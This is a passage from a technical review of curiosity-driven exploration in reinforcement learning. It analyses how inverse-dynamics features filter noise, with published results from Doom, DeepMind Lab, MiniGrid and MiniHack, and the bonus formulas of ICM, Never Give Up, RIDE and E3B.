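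Multi-step inverse models address merging by predicting the first action from two observations up to several steps apart. In the ring, an agent that gets from cell 1 to cell 3 in two steps must have started with "right", while one that gets to cell 0 must have started with "left" or "stay", so the features must distinguish cells 0 and 3. Lamb and colleagues proved that the coarsest encoding that supports all such predictions recovers the entire controlled state if that state changes deterministically, the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps, and the policy covers every state and ignores the noise. With multi-step prediction, the probe's accuracy on the robot arm rose to 99.83%.

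With a one-step inverse model, stronger filtering makes merging more likely. Recording which of nine equally likely cells the agent is in takes about 3.2 bits, but recording the remainder takes only 1.6. An information bottleneck that removes everything the inverse model doesn't need will therefore tend to keep the remainder rather than the cell. ICM has no bottleneck, so its features may retain the pictures on the walls, just as the features in *Montezuma's Revenge* retained the room, but they may also retain the static.

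### Important things that do not reveal the action

Even something the agent controls can be missing from the features if it adds no information about which action the agent took. *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment* (Mohamed, 2021) discusses a puzzle in which the agent has to push coloured boxes onto matching blocks. The agent's movement already shows which action it took, so the box's movement is redundant. Mohamed argues that inverse-dynamics features therefore represent all the boxes in much the same way, and that the agent loses interest in the others after moving one.

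In Mohamed's experiments, agents using the inverse features reached a maximum score of 1, while agents using features designed to capture everything the agent changes reached 5. The thesis proposes the latter features and tests them in environments built to show their advantages, but the redundancy argument does not depend on the scores.

Delayed effects are another difficulty. If a door opens ten steps after the agent presses a button, the observations just before and after the press may show nothing about the door. Badia and colleagues mention this as a limitation of using only two consecutive observations.

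Inverse-dynamics features can also discard things that the agent cannot control but that matter to it. Rakelly and colleagues tested this with *catcher*, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained an encoder on 50,000 transitions from a random policy, froze it and trained a second policy that saw only the encoder's features. When the encoder was trained with the inverse loss, a probe could not locate the fruit accurately from the features, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. Adding ten randomly coloured circles to the background made the results worse. They suggest that the encoder may have represented some of the circles instead of the fruit.

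They repeated the basic test with data from an expert player, and the features were still inadequate. An expert moves towards the fruit, so its policy depends on where the fruit is. But by the Bayes formula, the fruit's position adds no information about the action when the paddle's movement already reveals it, so the inverse loss does not favour recording that position.

These results probably overstate the danger for ICM. The encoder tested had a bottleneck meant to remove everything the inverse model did not need, while ICM's encoder might keep the fruit by default. ICM's policy also sees the raw frames, so it can catch fruit that φ leaves out, but it would get no curiosity reward for learning how that fruit behaves. Rakelly and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose features omit the colour of a traffic light because the car does not control it. With an ICM-style policy, the car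 could still see the light, but its intrinsic reward would not encourage it to learn what the light does.

Burda and colleagues considered these omissions when they rated four kinds of features against their three criteria. One kind comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | no | yes | yes |
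| Random features | maybe | maybe | yes |
| Variational autoencoder | yes | yes | no |
| Inverse-dynamics features | yes | maybe | no |

The "maybe" for the sufficiency of inverse-dynamics features seems right. They lost the fruit in *catcher* but kept the room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the loss function alone gave no reason to expect the second result. The "yes" for compactness is more generous, since Burda and colleagues define compact features as ones that also filter out irrelevant parts of the observation, which the inverse loss allows but does not require.

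Training the encoder in advance and then freezing it would make the features stable. But that requires images from the whole game, and an agent that acts at random mostly collects images from near the starting point. Since every option has a drawback, Burda and colleagues treat the choice of features as an empirical question.

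## Experiments with noise the agent cannot influence

Researchers have to measure how much noise stays in the features, because theory does not determine it. Pathak and colleagues ran the first test in the "sparse" version of their Doom task, where the agent starts 270 steps from the vest. They replaced a fixed region covering 40% of every image with white noise.

With noise, ICM still learned to find the vest. The variant that predicts pixels did much worse, although without noise it had learned the same task about as fast as ICM. This is good evidence that noise harms pixel-based curiosity and that ICM tolerates it better.

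It is less clear how reliably ICM succeeded. Pathak and colleagues report a "perfect score" in their text, but in the caption under the learning curves they write that ICM succeeds "most of the times". They describe three runs per method, so a single run may account for the difference.

### What the Doom test could show

Each image had 42 × 42 pixels, so the noise covered about 706 of them. If each noisy pixel behaved like the coin-toss pixel described earlier, together they would add about 176 to the squared error at every step. A steady reward from noise can make it worthwhile for the agent to avoid the vest, because finding the vest ends the episode.

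An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps. In training, the agent repeats each action for four steps, so it makes at most 525 decisions per episode, and the shortest route to the vest takes about 68 of them. An agent that takes this route receives the vest's reward of 1 but gives up the curiosity reward from the other 457 decisions. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a steady noise reward of just over 0.002 per decision is enough for the agent to get more reward by avoiding the vest. ICM's success suggests that the noise added little to its reward.

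The noise's fixed position makes this result more informative. The encoder applies the same filters across the whole image, so it cannot switch off only the noisy region. The inverse model has separate weights for features from different parts of the image and can ignore the noisy ones, but the noise would still be in φ and in the forward error. Either the filters became insensitive to white noise, or gradients from the forward loss reached the encoder and trained it to remove the noise. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

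Like the noise-free experiments, this test did not include random features. An untrained encoder would probably encode some of the noise, but nobody tested whether that would have stopped the agent from finding the vest.

### A television in DeepMind Lab

A larger test, in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018), gave a much less favourable result. It used DeepMind Lab, a simulator that generates a new 3D maze with new wall textures for every episode. Each episode lasts 1,800 decisions, and the agent earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal, then restarts from a random place. In the "very sparse" version, the agent never starts in the same room as the goal.

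A "television" covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view, and the experiments tested five versions of it. In the first, every pixel changed at random at every step, whatever the agent did. In the second, the noise pattern changed only when the agent used a special action. In the other three, the special action switched the television to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photographs.

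All the agents learned with PPO, either alone or with a bonus. Savinov and colleagues' own bonus, episodic curiosity, rewards observations that a trained network classifies as more than a few steps away from those in the agent's memory of the episode. They trained that network either in advance or together with the policy. The "grid oracle" rewards the agent for entering new cells of the maze, using its true coordinates, so noise in the image cannot affect the bonus. The scores below are averages over 30 runs.

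| Sparse | No television | Noise | Noise on action | 3 images | 10 images | 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Episodic curiosity, trained in advance | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| Episodic curiosity, trained with policy | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 | 24.3 | 26.6 | 18.5 |
| Grid oracle | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 |

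| Very sparse | No television | Noise | Noise on action | 3 images | 10 images | 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Episodic curiosity, trained in advance | 24.7 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| Episodic curiosity, trained with policy | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 |
| Grid oracle | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 |

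With uncontrolled noise, ICM lost about two thirds of its score in the sparse task and almost half in the very sparse one. A failure of the filter may not explain all of this loss, because PPO alone, which has no curiosity reward to corrupt, also lost more than half of its score in the sparse task.

### Is the policy or the reward to blame?

The television can hurt an ICM agent's performance through both its curiosity reward and its policy, which reads the raw image. An agent trained with PPO alone has no curiosity reward, so the drop in its performance when the television is added gives a rough estimate of the harm done through the policy.

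In the sparse task, PPO alone lost 15.4 points and ICM lost 16.1, a difference of only 0.7 points attributable to the curiosity reward. The published spread between runs implies a standard error of about 1.1 for this difference, so the true value could easily be zero. In the very sparse task, PPO alone lost nothing and ICM lost 5.2 points, so by the same calculation the entire loss is attributable to curiosity.

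A weakness of the second result is that PPO alone had learned little in the very sparse task even without a television, so the noise could lower its score only slightly. The grid oracle's agents had learned to navigate well, and they lost about a third of their score even though the noise could not affect their bonus. Comparing the proportion of its score that each method lost may therefore be fairer. The table shows how many points of ICM's loss are left to attribute to the curiosity reward under three estimates of the policy's share.

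| Estimate of the policy's share | Sparse (ICM lost 16.1) | Very sparse (ICM lost 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points as PPO alone | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Same proportion as PPO alone | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Same proportion as the grid oracle | 8.6 | 1.3 |

The curiosity reward may account for 4% to 53% of the loss in the sparse task and for a quarter to all of it in the very sparse task. Neither control is ideal, since PPO alone explores less than ICM is meant to and the grid oracle explores far better. The data do not establish how much of the loss is due to the curiosity reward.

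Other results are harder to reconcile with a working filter. ICM scored below PPO alone in all ten television versions, although it was 2.6 points ahead in the very sparse task without a television. If the filter had merely made the curiosity reward useless, the agent should have scored about the same as PPO alone.

The scores also do not suggest that ICM was better protected against the kind of noise it was designed to ignore. A filter that removes what the agent cannot affect should help most with uncontrolled noise, but ICM was 3.9 and 2.7 points behind PPO alone with that noise, and only 2.2 and 0.4 points behind when the agent triggered the noise. PPO alone did worse with agent-triggered noise, perhaps partly because it had an extra, useless action to learn about.

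Some of the gap between PPO alone and ICM might come from their settings rather than their rewards, because Savinov and colleagues tuned each method separately on the sparse task. The setting that encourages random actions was 0.0042 for ICM and 0.0011 for PPO, and ICM also had a higher learning rate.

### Why Doom and DeepMind Lab might differ

A faulty copy of ICM is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because Savinov and colleagues also ran their implementation on the Doom tasks without noise, and the results agreed with those from 2017. But they added the television only to the DeepMind Lab mazes, so the two noise experiments differ in several respects.

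One difference is that the Doom maze is the same in every episode, so the forward model can gradually learn it and the agent can learn a fixed route to the vest. In DeepMind Lab, both have to handle unfamiliar layouts and textures. The Doom agent's policy also had a memory, while Savinov and colleagues used a policy without one. Memory may help when the agent cannot see part of the maze.

The two losses were also weighted differently in DeepMind Lab. Savinov and colleagues list a "forward inverse ratio" of 0.2 for Doom, which matches the 2017 value of β, and 0.96 for DeepMind Lab. If this ratio means the same as β, the inverse loss outweighed the forward loss in Doom, but the forward loss counted 24 times as much as the inverse loss in DeepMind Lab.

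This reversal could have reduced the noise that got through rather than increased it. If the forward loss trains the encoder, giving that loss more weight should push unpredictable features out more strongly. It would also weaken the protection against collapse, so the features might lose details of the maze along with the noise. That could explain why curiosity helped so little in DeepMind Lab even without a television. If the forward loss does not train the encoder, the ratio of the loss weights should matter much less.

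The curiosity reward also had more influence in DeepMind Lab, where its weight was 0.55 and a goal was worth 10 points. In Doom, the weight was 0.01 and a goal was worth 5 points after scaling. Relative to one goal, the weight was therefore about 27 times larger in DeepMind Lab. This comparison is rough because the scale of the features isn't fixed. But if similar amounts of noise remained in both sets of features, the noise would have distracted the DeepMind Lab agent more.

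Finally, the static may not have been the only distraction. Even without a television, the ICM agents in these mazes tended to fire their weapon, which changes the image they see. If static makes goals harder to find, the agent gets less reward from the task, and the curiosity reward has more influence on what it learns. ICM could then fall behind PPO alone even if its features ignored the static. None of these explanations has been tested separately.

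### Random objects in separate rooms

An experiment that adds static to part of every image cannot test whether an agent will seek out noise. Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *World Discovery Models*, using a small two-dimensional world with a central room and four rooms around it. The agent starts in the middle and sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. It has 400 steps to explore and receives no task reward.

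In the first experiment, one room contained an object that stayed in place during the episode. Another contained a "white noise" object, which jumped to a random cell of its room at every step. A later experiment replaced the white noise object with a "Brownian" one, which moved one cell at a time in a random direction. The agent could not influence any of these objects. The table shows how many of the 400 steps the trained agents spent with each object in view.

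| Agent | Fixed object | White noise | Fixed object (second experiment) | Brownian object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 14.1 | 24.6 | 41.1 | 16.7 |
| Error in predicted observations | 0.1 | 158.3 | 0.1 | 357.3 |
| ICM | 144.8 | 23.8 | 0.5 | 358.3 |

With white noise, the filter worked almost perfectly. The agent rewarded for errors in predicting observations went to the noise and hardly ever saw the fixed object. The ICM agent saw the noise no more often than an agent acting at random, and it spent over a third of the episode near the fixed object. The result was similar when Azar and colleagues placed the fixed object in any of three rooms, so the agent had to search for it.

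The filter made no visible difference with the Brownian object. The ICM agent watched the object for about 90% of the episode, as did the agent with no filter. Azar and colleagues attribute this to the structure in the object's movement. The Bayes formula suggests why structure should matter.

The agent's view moves with it, so when no wall is in sight, the inverse model can detect the agent's movement only from the apparent movement of an object in view. If the agent is equally likely to take each of five actions, staying put or moving in one of four directions, the lowest possible inverse loss without an object in view is ln 5, or about 1.61. A fixed object reveals the action completely, because it appears to shift one cell in the direction opposite to the agent's movement.

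The apparent motion of a Brownian object also provides considerable information about the agent's action. If the object appears to shift two cells right, it must have moved right while the agent moved left. If it shifts one cell, the agent must have stayed put. A diagonal shift leaves two possible actions, and no shift leaves four. Averaged over all the combinations, the loss falls to about 0.55. Training therefore strongly favors features that encode the object's position, and the object's next random step then becomes an irreducible error.

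The white-noise object's new position is unrelated to its old one, so tracking the object barely helps the inverse model infer the agent's action. The features can therefore leave it out.

This explanation is an inference, since Azar and colleagues did not examine what their ICM features contained. It is consistent with the theory, because the proofs that inverse models ignore noise do not cover this case. They assume that each observation reveals everything the agent controls, and a 5 × 5 view of empty floor does not reveal the agent's position. The static in Doom and DeepMind Lab stays fixed to the screen, so it cannot serve as a landmark. Leaves on a real tree might, because the whole tree moves across the view when the agent turns.

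Azar and colleagues also tried a longer maze, with a white-noise object in the first room. The ICM agent saw the object in the second room in 27% of episodes, in the third in 14% and in the fourth in 6.5%, and it never reached the fifth. An agent acting at random saw the second room's object in 1% of episodes. An agent using their own method, which rewards observations that improve predictions of the future, reached the last room in up to 82% of episodes. They had no noise-free version of the maze, so ICM may have stalled because of the long route rather than the noise.

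These results come from a modified ICM. Azar and colleagues added a recurrent network, which gives the module a memory of earlier observations, and rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the memory's state. They call the change slight, but noise could enter through this memory, which the original module lacks. In 2025, Hou and colleagues ran a maze test that included a wall of random pixels. They report that all the existing methods they compared performed worse with noise, especially when an action triggered it.

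### Distractors that resemble the real signals

White noise looks nothing like the parts of an observation that an agent controls. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) set a harder problem for simulated robots whose observations are lists of numbers, such as joint positions. They added 50 or 100 numbers that the robot's actions could not affect. Many resembled the original numbers in scale and rhythm, and others drifted steadily over the episode, as rewards often do.

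One of the methods Liu and colleagues compared uses a multi-step inverse model, with observations three steps apart. After training it, they set each number in the observations to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They then trained a new agent on only the numbers that mattered most, keeping as many as there were real ones.

This selection worked better than the full observation in three of four settings. In *cheetah run*, with 50 distractors, the average return rose from 113 to 285, while an agent given only the real numbers reached 472. In *reacher hard*, two of the six selected numbers were distractors, and the return was 28, compared with 925 for the six real numbers. In *finger spin*, more than half of the selected numbers were distractors, and the agent did worse than with the full observation.

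Liu and colleagues attribute the *reacher* result to the two distractors that passed the selection. A more likely cause is that the selection left out two of the six real numbers. In an easier version of the task, an agent that received all six real numbers and six distractors still averaged 748. Those distractors did not imitate real signals, but that difference probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 748 and 28. As with the fruit in *catcher*, the task may depend on information that an inverse model does not need.

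Another experiment tested distractors that are related to the policy. A hidden random process disturbed the robot's actions and also drove 12 extra distractors. On average over three tasks, the share of correct selections fell from 87% to 73%. The share was 83% when the process affected only the actions and 87% when it affected only the distractors. The Bayes formula predicts this effect when the policy depends on the noise.

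The damage varied between tasks. In *walker walk*, the inverse model selected on average 8.4 of the 12 related distractors, and in *reacher hard* it selected none. Liu and colleagues' method compares runs under an ordinary policy with runs under random actions and keeps the numbers that differ between the two. It was about equally accurate with and without the hidden process.

None of these agents received a curiosity reward, so the study does not directly show how ICM would explore. But it does test ICM's assumption that learning to predict actions separates what an agent controls from what it does not. When distractors resembled real signals, the separation was useful but often incomplete.

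### Does filtering explain success in ordinary games?

ICM also does well in games without added noise. If filtering were the reason, inverse-dynamics features should clearly beat random features, which are not trained to leave out what the agent cannot affect. Burda and colleagues compared the two in 48 Atari games. Their agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that an episode had ended, and the score was used only to evaluate them.

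Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%, a difference of about two games. A figure caption gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period. In the direct comparison, inverse-dynamics features won in 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48. If the two kinds of features were equally good and each game were a coin toss, inverse-dynamics features would win at least that many games about a third of the time.

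Burda and colleagues attribute the strong performance of random features partly to their stability, which gives the forward model a fixed target to learn. Atari images are also simple enough for random features to keep most of the useful information. Variational autoencoder features, which are learned without training on action prediction, did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features.

These games may have contained little for the filter to remove, so the near-tie does not show that it fails. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of agents getting stuck on randomness in them. Score is also an imperfect measure of exploration, and in a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones. But ICM's success in Atari is not evidence for the filter either, since features not trained on inverse dynamics did almost as well.

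The same doubt applies to navigation. In Burda and colleagues' nine-room maze, which resembles the one in Doom, agents that received curiosity rewards and a reward at the goal typically learned to reach it every time, whether they used inverse-dynamics or random features. ICM's results in Doom without noise may therefore owe less to the inverse model than they seemed to in 2017.

The best evidence for training the features comes from *Super Mario Bros.*, where only agents with inverse-dynamics features carried over what they had learned when the colours changed from day to night. A filter should achieve this, because the change alters much of the image but not what the actions do. Training an encoder to recognise actions should make it respond to movement rather than to the colour of the sky.

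The result comes from a single pair of levels, and Burda and colleagues say it needs more analysis. The transfer was also weaker than between levels with similar colours, perhaps because the new level was harder as well as darker. The features are also only part of the agent, whose policy still takes raw pixels as input. In Pathak and colleagues' Mario experiments, an agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 711 there but only 32 on a night-time level. After more training on curiosity alone, it reached 466, compared with 400 for an agent given the same amount of training on the new level from the start.

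The evidence for the filter therefore comes mainly from experiments with white noise, which ICM filtered out in Doom and in the five-room world. The DeepMind Lab scores suggest that even this result may not hold in harder mazes, and the experiment with the Brownian object shows that randomness can attract the agent when it helps to reveal the agent's movements. Badia and colleagues tested inverse-dynamics features in a maze whose walls change colour at random, but their bonus does not reward prediction error. None of the ICM experiments with noise the agent cannot influence included random features as a comparison, so they cannot show how much of the protection comes from learning to predict actions.

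## The same features in bonuses that do not reward prediction error

When an ICM agent gets stuck watching a Brownian object, the features may be letting noise through, or prediction error may be a poor reward even with good features. Three later methods help separate these explanations. They also train an encoder φ to predict actions, but they reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar observations or causing changes instead of for prediction error.

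With these bonuses, φ has to leave out predictable distractors as well as random ones. ICM gives no reward for a clock on the screen once the forward model has learned how the clock advances. But if the agent is rewarded for observations unlike earlier ones and φ encodes the clock, every new reading earns a reward.

### Nearest neighbours in a maze of changing colours

Never Give Up, the Atari agent that Badia and colleagues designed, uses an episodic bonus, an intrinsic reward for observations unlike those already seen in the current episode. Its memory stores the features of every observation and starts empty in each new episode. For a new observation x, the agent finds the ten nearest neighbours of φ(x) in this memory and computes

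r = 1 / (√(Σ K(φ(x), φᵢ)) + c), where K(φ(x), φᵢ) = ε / (d²/d̄² + ε).

Here φᵢ is one of the neighbours, d is its distance from φ(x), and d̄² is a running average of the squared distances to the neighbours. The similarity K is 1 for identical features and close to 0 at a typical distance, so the sum works as a soft count of earlier visits. The constants ε and c are small.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and c is 0.001, as in the maze experiment below. If all ten neighbours match the new features exactly, the sum is 10 and the reward is about 0.32. If all ten lie at the average distance, the sum is only about 0.1 and the reward is about 3.2. Noise that makes a familiar place look like a typical new one therefore multiplies the reward there by ten. The algorithm treats very small distances as zero, so slight noise in φ does not raise the reward.

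Badia and colleagues explain the role of φ using the example of an agent in a busy city. If the features recorded pedestrians and vehicles, the agent could collect large rewards without doing anything, because new arrangements of them would keep appearing.

They tested the filter in Random Disco Maze, a task with no reward of its own. Each episode takes place in a new maze of 21 × 21 cells, which the agent sees in full. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and stepping into a wall ends the episode. At every step, each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random. A hundred pieces of wall would allow 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) colourings, so the agent is unlikely to see the same image twice.

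With trained features, the agent learned to explore any maze of this kind. It followed each branch as far as it could and then backtracked, often for a few dozen steps, to reach somewhere new. Badia and colleagues plotted the percentage of positions each agent visited, and neither comparison agent showed this behaviour. One used the same bonus with an untrained encoder. The other used random network distillation (RND), which trains a network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network and rewards the agent where the copy is still inaccurate. Both learned to avoid the walls, since surviving longer brings more reward. But neither had an incentive to explore, because stepping back and forth between two cells produced new colours at every step.

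The ICM experiments lacked this comparison. The bonus, the maze and the noise were the same for trained and untrained features, so training the encoder must explain the difference. The wall colours cannot have remained strong enough in the trained features to dominate the distances, although probes found that Never Give Up's features in *Montezuma's Revenge* held room information that action prediction hardly needs.

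However, the maze suits the inverse model unusually well. The agent's position is always visible, and every move that does not end the episode changes it, so the model can infer the action from the movement. There are no blocked moves, where the model would have to guess the action from how often the policy takes it, and the model does not need a landmark as it did with the Brownian object. The result confirms the Bayes argument where its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about settings where they fail.

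### Novelty that bypasses the features

The full Never Give Up agent multiplies its episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 that reflects novelty over all of training. RND computes this factor from the raw observations, so noise can enter the reward without passing through φ.

On Atari, the factor helped in one game and may have hurt in another. With a single exploring policy, the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* was 8,700 with the factor and 3,000 without it, while in *Pitfall!* it was 9,400 with and 15,200 without. Badia and colleagues suggest that the on-screen timer in *Pitfall!* gives RND a false source of novelty, though they also mention that many rooms look alike and that RND draws agents towards danger. The *Pitfall!* scores varied so much over three runs that the difference might be due to chance.

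In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness more directly by attaching a frame of white noise to the picture in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They compared Never Give Up with their own method, RECODE, which groups similar features into clusters and counts visits to each cluster over thousands of episodes. Both used features trained to predict actions, but only Never Give Up had the RND factor. With the noise added, Never Give Up's performance fell considerably. RECODE's average score stayed about the same, though its scores varied more between runs.

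Saade and colleagues blame the RND factor, and their result supports the view that the features themselves removed most of the white noise. But RECODE also has some protection of its own. When an observation lies far from every cluster, RECODE creates a new cluster only with a certain probability, so a single outlier has little effect. The noise test also had no version with untrained features, so it is weaker evidence than Random Disco Maze that training the features helps.

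### Rewarding the size of a change

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, trained φ with an inverse and a forward model, as in ICM, but rewarded the agent for how far its action moved the features:

r = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N(sₜ₊₁).

N is the number of times the agent has seen the new observation in the current episode. The forward model still helps to train φ, but its error is not part of the reward.

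RIDE explored further than ICM, which rewards prediction error, in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and balls. Agents trained without task reward had 200 steps to explore a row of ten connected rooms. When the maze was the same in every episode, RIDE reached the tenth room and ICM reached the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, RIDE still explored all ten rooms, but ICM reached only the second.

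ICM's reward also no longer differed between actions. The table shows the average intrinsic reward after training for three kinds of action in a seven-room maze.

| Agent | Opening a door | Turning | Moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0071 | 0.0181 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 |

Both agents learned their features in the same way, so the problem here seems to be prediction error. A trained forward model predicts a door opening about as well as a step forward, but opening the door still changes the features a great deal.

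RIDE's count matters as much as its features. Without the count, the agent learned to go back and forth between two states whose features were far apart, and visited at most ten different states per episode in a twelve-room maze, compared with about 100 when the count was included. A bonus made of the count alone solved none of the tasks, and neither did a version that measured changes in the raw observations instead of in φ. Raileanu and Rocktäschel did not try an untrained encoder.

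### RIDE's noisy television

Raileanu and Rocktäschel repeat Pathak and colleagues' "no incentive" argument and conclude that RIDE should be robust to noise. To test this, they added a ball to the seven-room task and made it change to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. RIDE still performed well. ICM's performance dropped because the ball attracted its agent, and an agent rewarded for rarely seen states needed more training.

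The agent's action triggers this noise, so the test does not show whether φ removes uncontrolled noise. The "no incentive" argument does not explain RIDE's success either. A change of colour reveals that the agent took the special action, so encoding the colour helps the inverse model predict that action. ICM's attraction to the ball suggests that its features did encode the colour, and RIDE trains its features with the same two losses.

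The rest of the formula offers a more likely explanation. MiniGrid has only six colours. If the agent stands still and triggers the colour change sixty times, it sees each colour about ten times, and the count N cuts the reward for another change to about a third of its original size. The ball also fills just one tile, so its colour may change the features less than an opening door does, though Raileanu and Rocktäschel did not measure this. A screen that kept showing new images would be a much harder test, because N would stay at 1.

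Uncontrolled noise can disable the count in the same way. RIDE counts complete observations rather than features, so in Random Disco Maze nearly every observation would have a count of 1. The agent could then return to stepping between two states with distant features, even if φ ignored the colours perfectly, because the filter affects only the numerator of RIDE's formula and not the count.

### An ellipse around the episode

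Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, set out to replace this count. They confirmed that RIDE failed or learned much more slowly without it, as did two similar methods, and pointed out that it becomes meaningless when every observation is unique. Their method, E3B, computes novelty within the episode from φ alone:

b = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI.

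The sum runs over the earlier observations in the episode. I is the identity matrix, and λ, set to 0.1 in most experiments, makes C invertible. The training signal for φ comes only from an inverse model.

Suppose there are two features and the agent has spent ten steps at a place with features (1, 0). Then C has 10.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the bonus for any point (x, y) is x²/10.1 + y²/0.1. Another step at (1, 0) earns 0.099, while a first visit to (0, 1) earns 10. After that visit, the second diagonal entry rises to 1.1, and another step there earns 0.91. Points with the same bonus lie on an ellipse that is long in the direction the agent has explored more and narrow in the other.

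If each state had a feature equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, E3B's bonus would be almost exactly one divided by the number of earlier visits to that state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that in discrete navigation tasks, the bonus approximates a count of visits to each position.

The formula also limits the effect of noise that φ lets through. Suppose the first feature stays at 1 and a coin toss sets the second to +1 or −1 at each step. After 100 steps, both diagonal entries of C are about 100, so the bonus is about 0.02, compared with 0.01 without the noise. With η = 1, the same coin toss would keep ICM's reward at 0.5 or more forever. E3B's bonus shrinks despite the noise because the noise varies in only one direction, and C soon becomes large in that direction.

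Noise spread over many features keeps earning a bonus for longer. E3B typically uses 256 to 1,024 features, and random images could keep producing new feature directions for hundreds of steps. Hou and colleagues write that bonuses of this kind need a sufficiently diverse memory of the episode before they can reliably escape randomness. The memory is also cleared at the end of the episode, so the noise becomes rewarding again in the next one.

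### E3B on MiniHack

Henaff and colleagues tested E3B on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeons built on the game *NetHack*. Nine are mainly about navigation and seven about skills such as using a magic wand. Each observation contains a map, a list of statistics and a text message. One statistic is a clock that advances on nearly every step, so almost every observation is unique.

NovelD, which rewards only the first visit to each observation in an episode, failed on all but two tasks because of the clock. When Henaff and colleagues restricted the count to the agent's position, NovelD did very well on the navigation tasks but failed on the skill tasks. Counting only the messages gave roughly the opposite result. E3B received the entire observation, performed well on both groups of tasks, and had the best overall result of the methods tested, which included ICM and RIDE.

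E3B did significantly worse across the tasks when its encoder was replaced with either an untrained one or one that shared its weights with the policy network. Like the Random Disco Maze results, this shows that training φ to predict actions can make a large difference even when the reward is not based on prediction error.

It is less clear that the gain comes from filtering. A trained encoder may also represent useful things better, such as the objects the agent picks up. The clock's movement also gives the inverse model a little information about the action, because the clock usually stands still when the agent walks into a wall or looks through its inventory, so it is not a pure distractor. And because the clock is regular, these tasks don't test how φ handles random noise.

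Trained features are not always better, either. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tried E3B in *Montezuma's Revenge* with both trained and random encoders, and a fixed random encoder worked best. E3B still did poorly there, which they attribute to its memory covering only one episode. Good features also do not guarantee that a novelty formula works, since Never Give Up's nearest-neighbour bonus did poorly on MiniHack in the same study.

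Changing the reward improved exploration in Habitat, a simulator of real homes. Henaff and colleagues trained agents on exploration bonuses alone and measured how much of an unfamiliar home each one saw. Agents trained with E3B saw significantly more than those trained with ICM, although both methods train the encoder with an inverse model. As in MiniGrid, prediction error seems to have a weakness when surroundings change from episode to episode, one that better features would not fix.

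### Why agent-triggered noise still looks new

The best evidence that these features filter out noise the agent cannot influence comes from Random Disco Maze, and Noisy Montezuma supports it. Both results depend on the noise being useless for recognising actions. If pressing a button replaces the picture on a screen, the new picture shows that the button was pressed, so training favours a φ that records the change.

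If φ encodes the picture, none of the three formulas can exclude it, because they measure how much an observation differs from earlier ones, regardless of whether the agent caused the difference. In Never Give Up, a random picture lies far from its neighbours in memory, so K is small and the reward is large. In RIDE, replacing one picture with another changes the features, which produces a reward even if the agent did not choose the new picture. In E3B, the picture's features point in a direction that earlier observations have not covered, which also raises the reward.

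How long the reward lasts depends on how varied the outcomes are. The table shows what the formulas imply if φ clearly encodes the distractor and the rest of the observation stays the same.

| Distractor recorded in φ | ICM | Never Give Up | RIDE | E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular clock that never repeats | fades once learned | stays high | stays high | fades if few features record it |
| Coin toss | never fades | fades within the episode | fades within the episode | fades within the episode |
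| Random pictures that never repeat | never fades | stays high | stays high | fades once they fill the available directions |

A television with few pictures, such as RIDE's six-coloured ball, is therefore a much easier test for these bonuses than for ICM. *CIG* (2026) has since included E3B in a comparison on MiniGrid tasks with and without a noisy television.

In MiniHack, the problem occurred without any random noise. The agent originally had 78 actions in the skill tasks, many of them useless. Trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper produces one message, and fighting when there is no enemy produces another. Henaff and colleagues saw E3B agents perform such actions to get the messages, and none of the methods they tested solved the tasks. They suspect that φ kept the messages because the messages help identify the action. They then removed the useless actions from the seven skill tasks,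 so E3B's scores there come from a setting where the agent could no longer trigger most of these distractions.

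## Why noise that the agent triggers gets through the filter

The Bayes argument lets a perfect inverse model ignore noise only if the noise behaves the same way whatever the agent does. If an action changes the noise, the formula becomes

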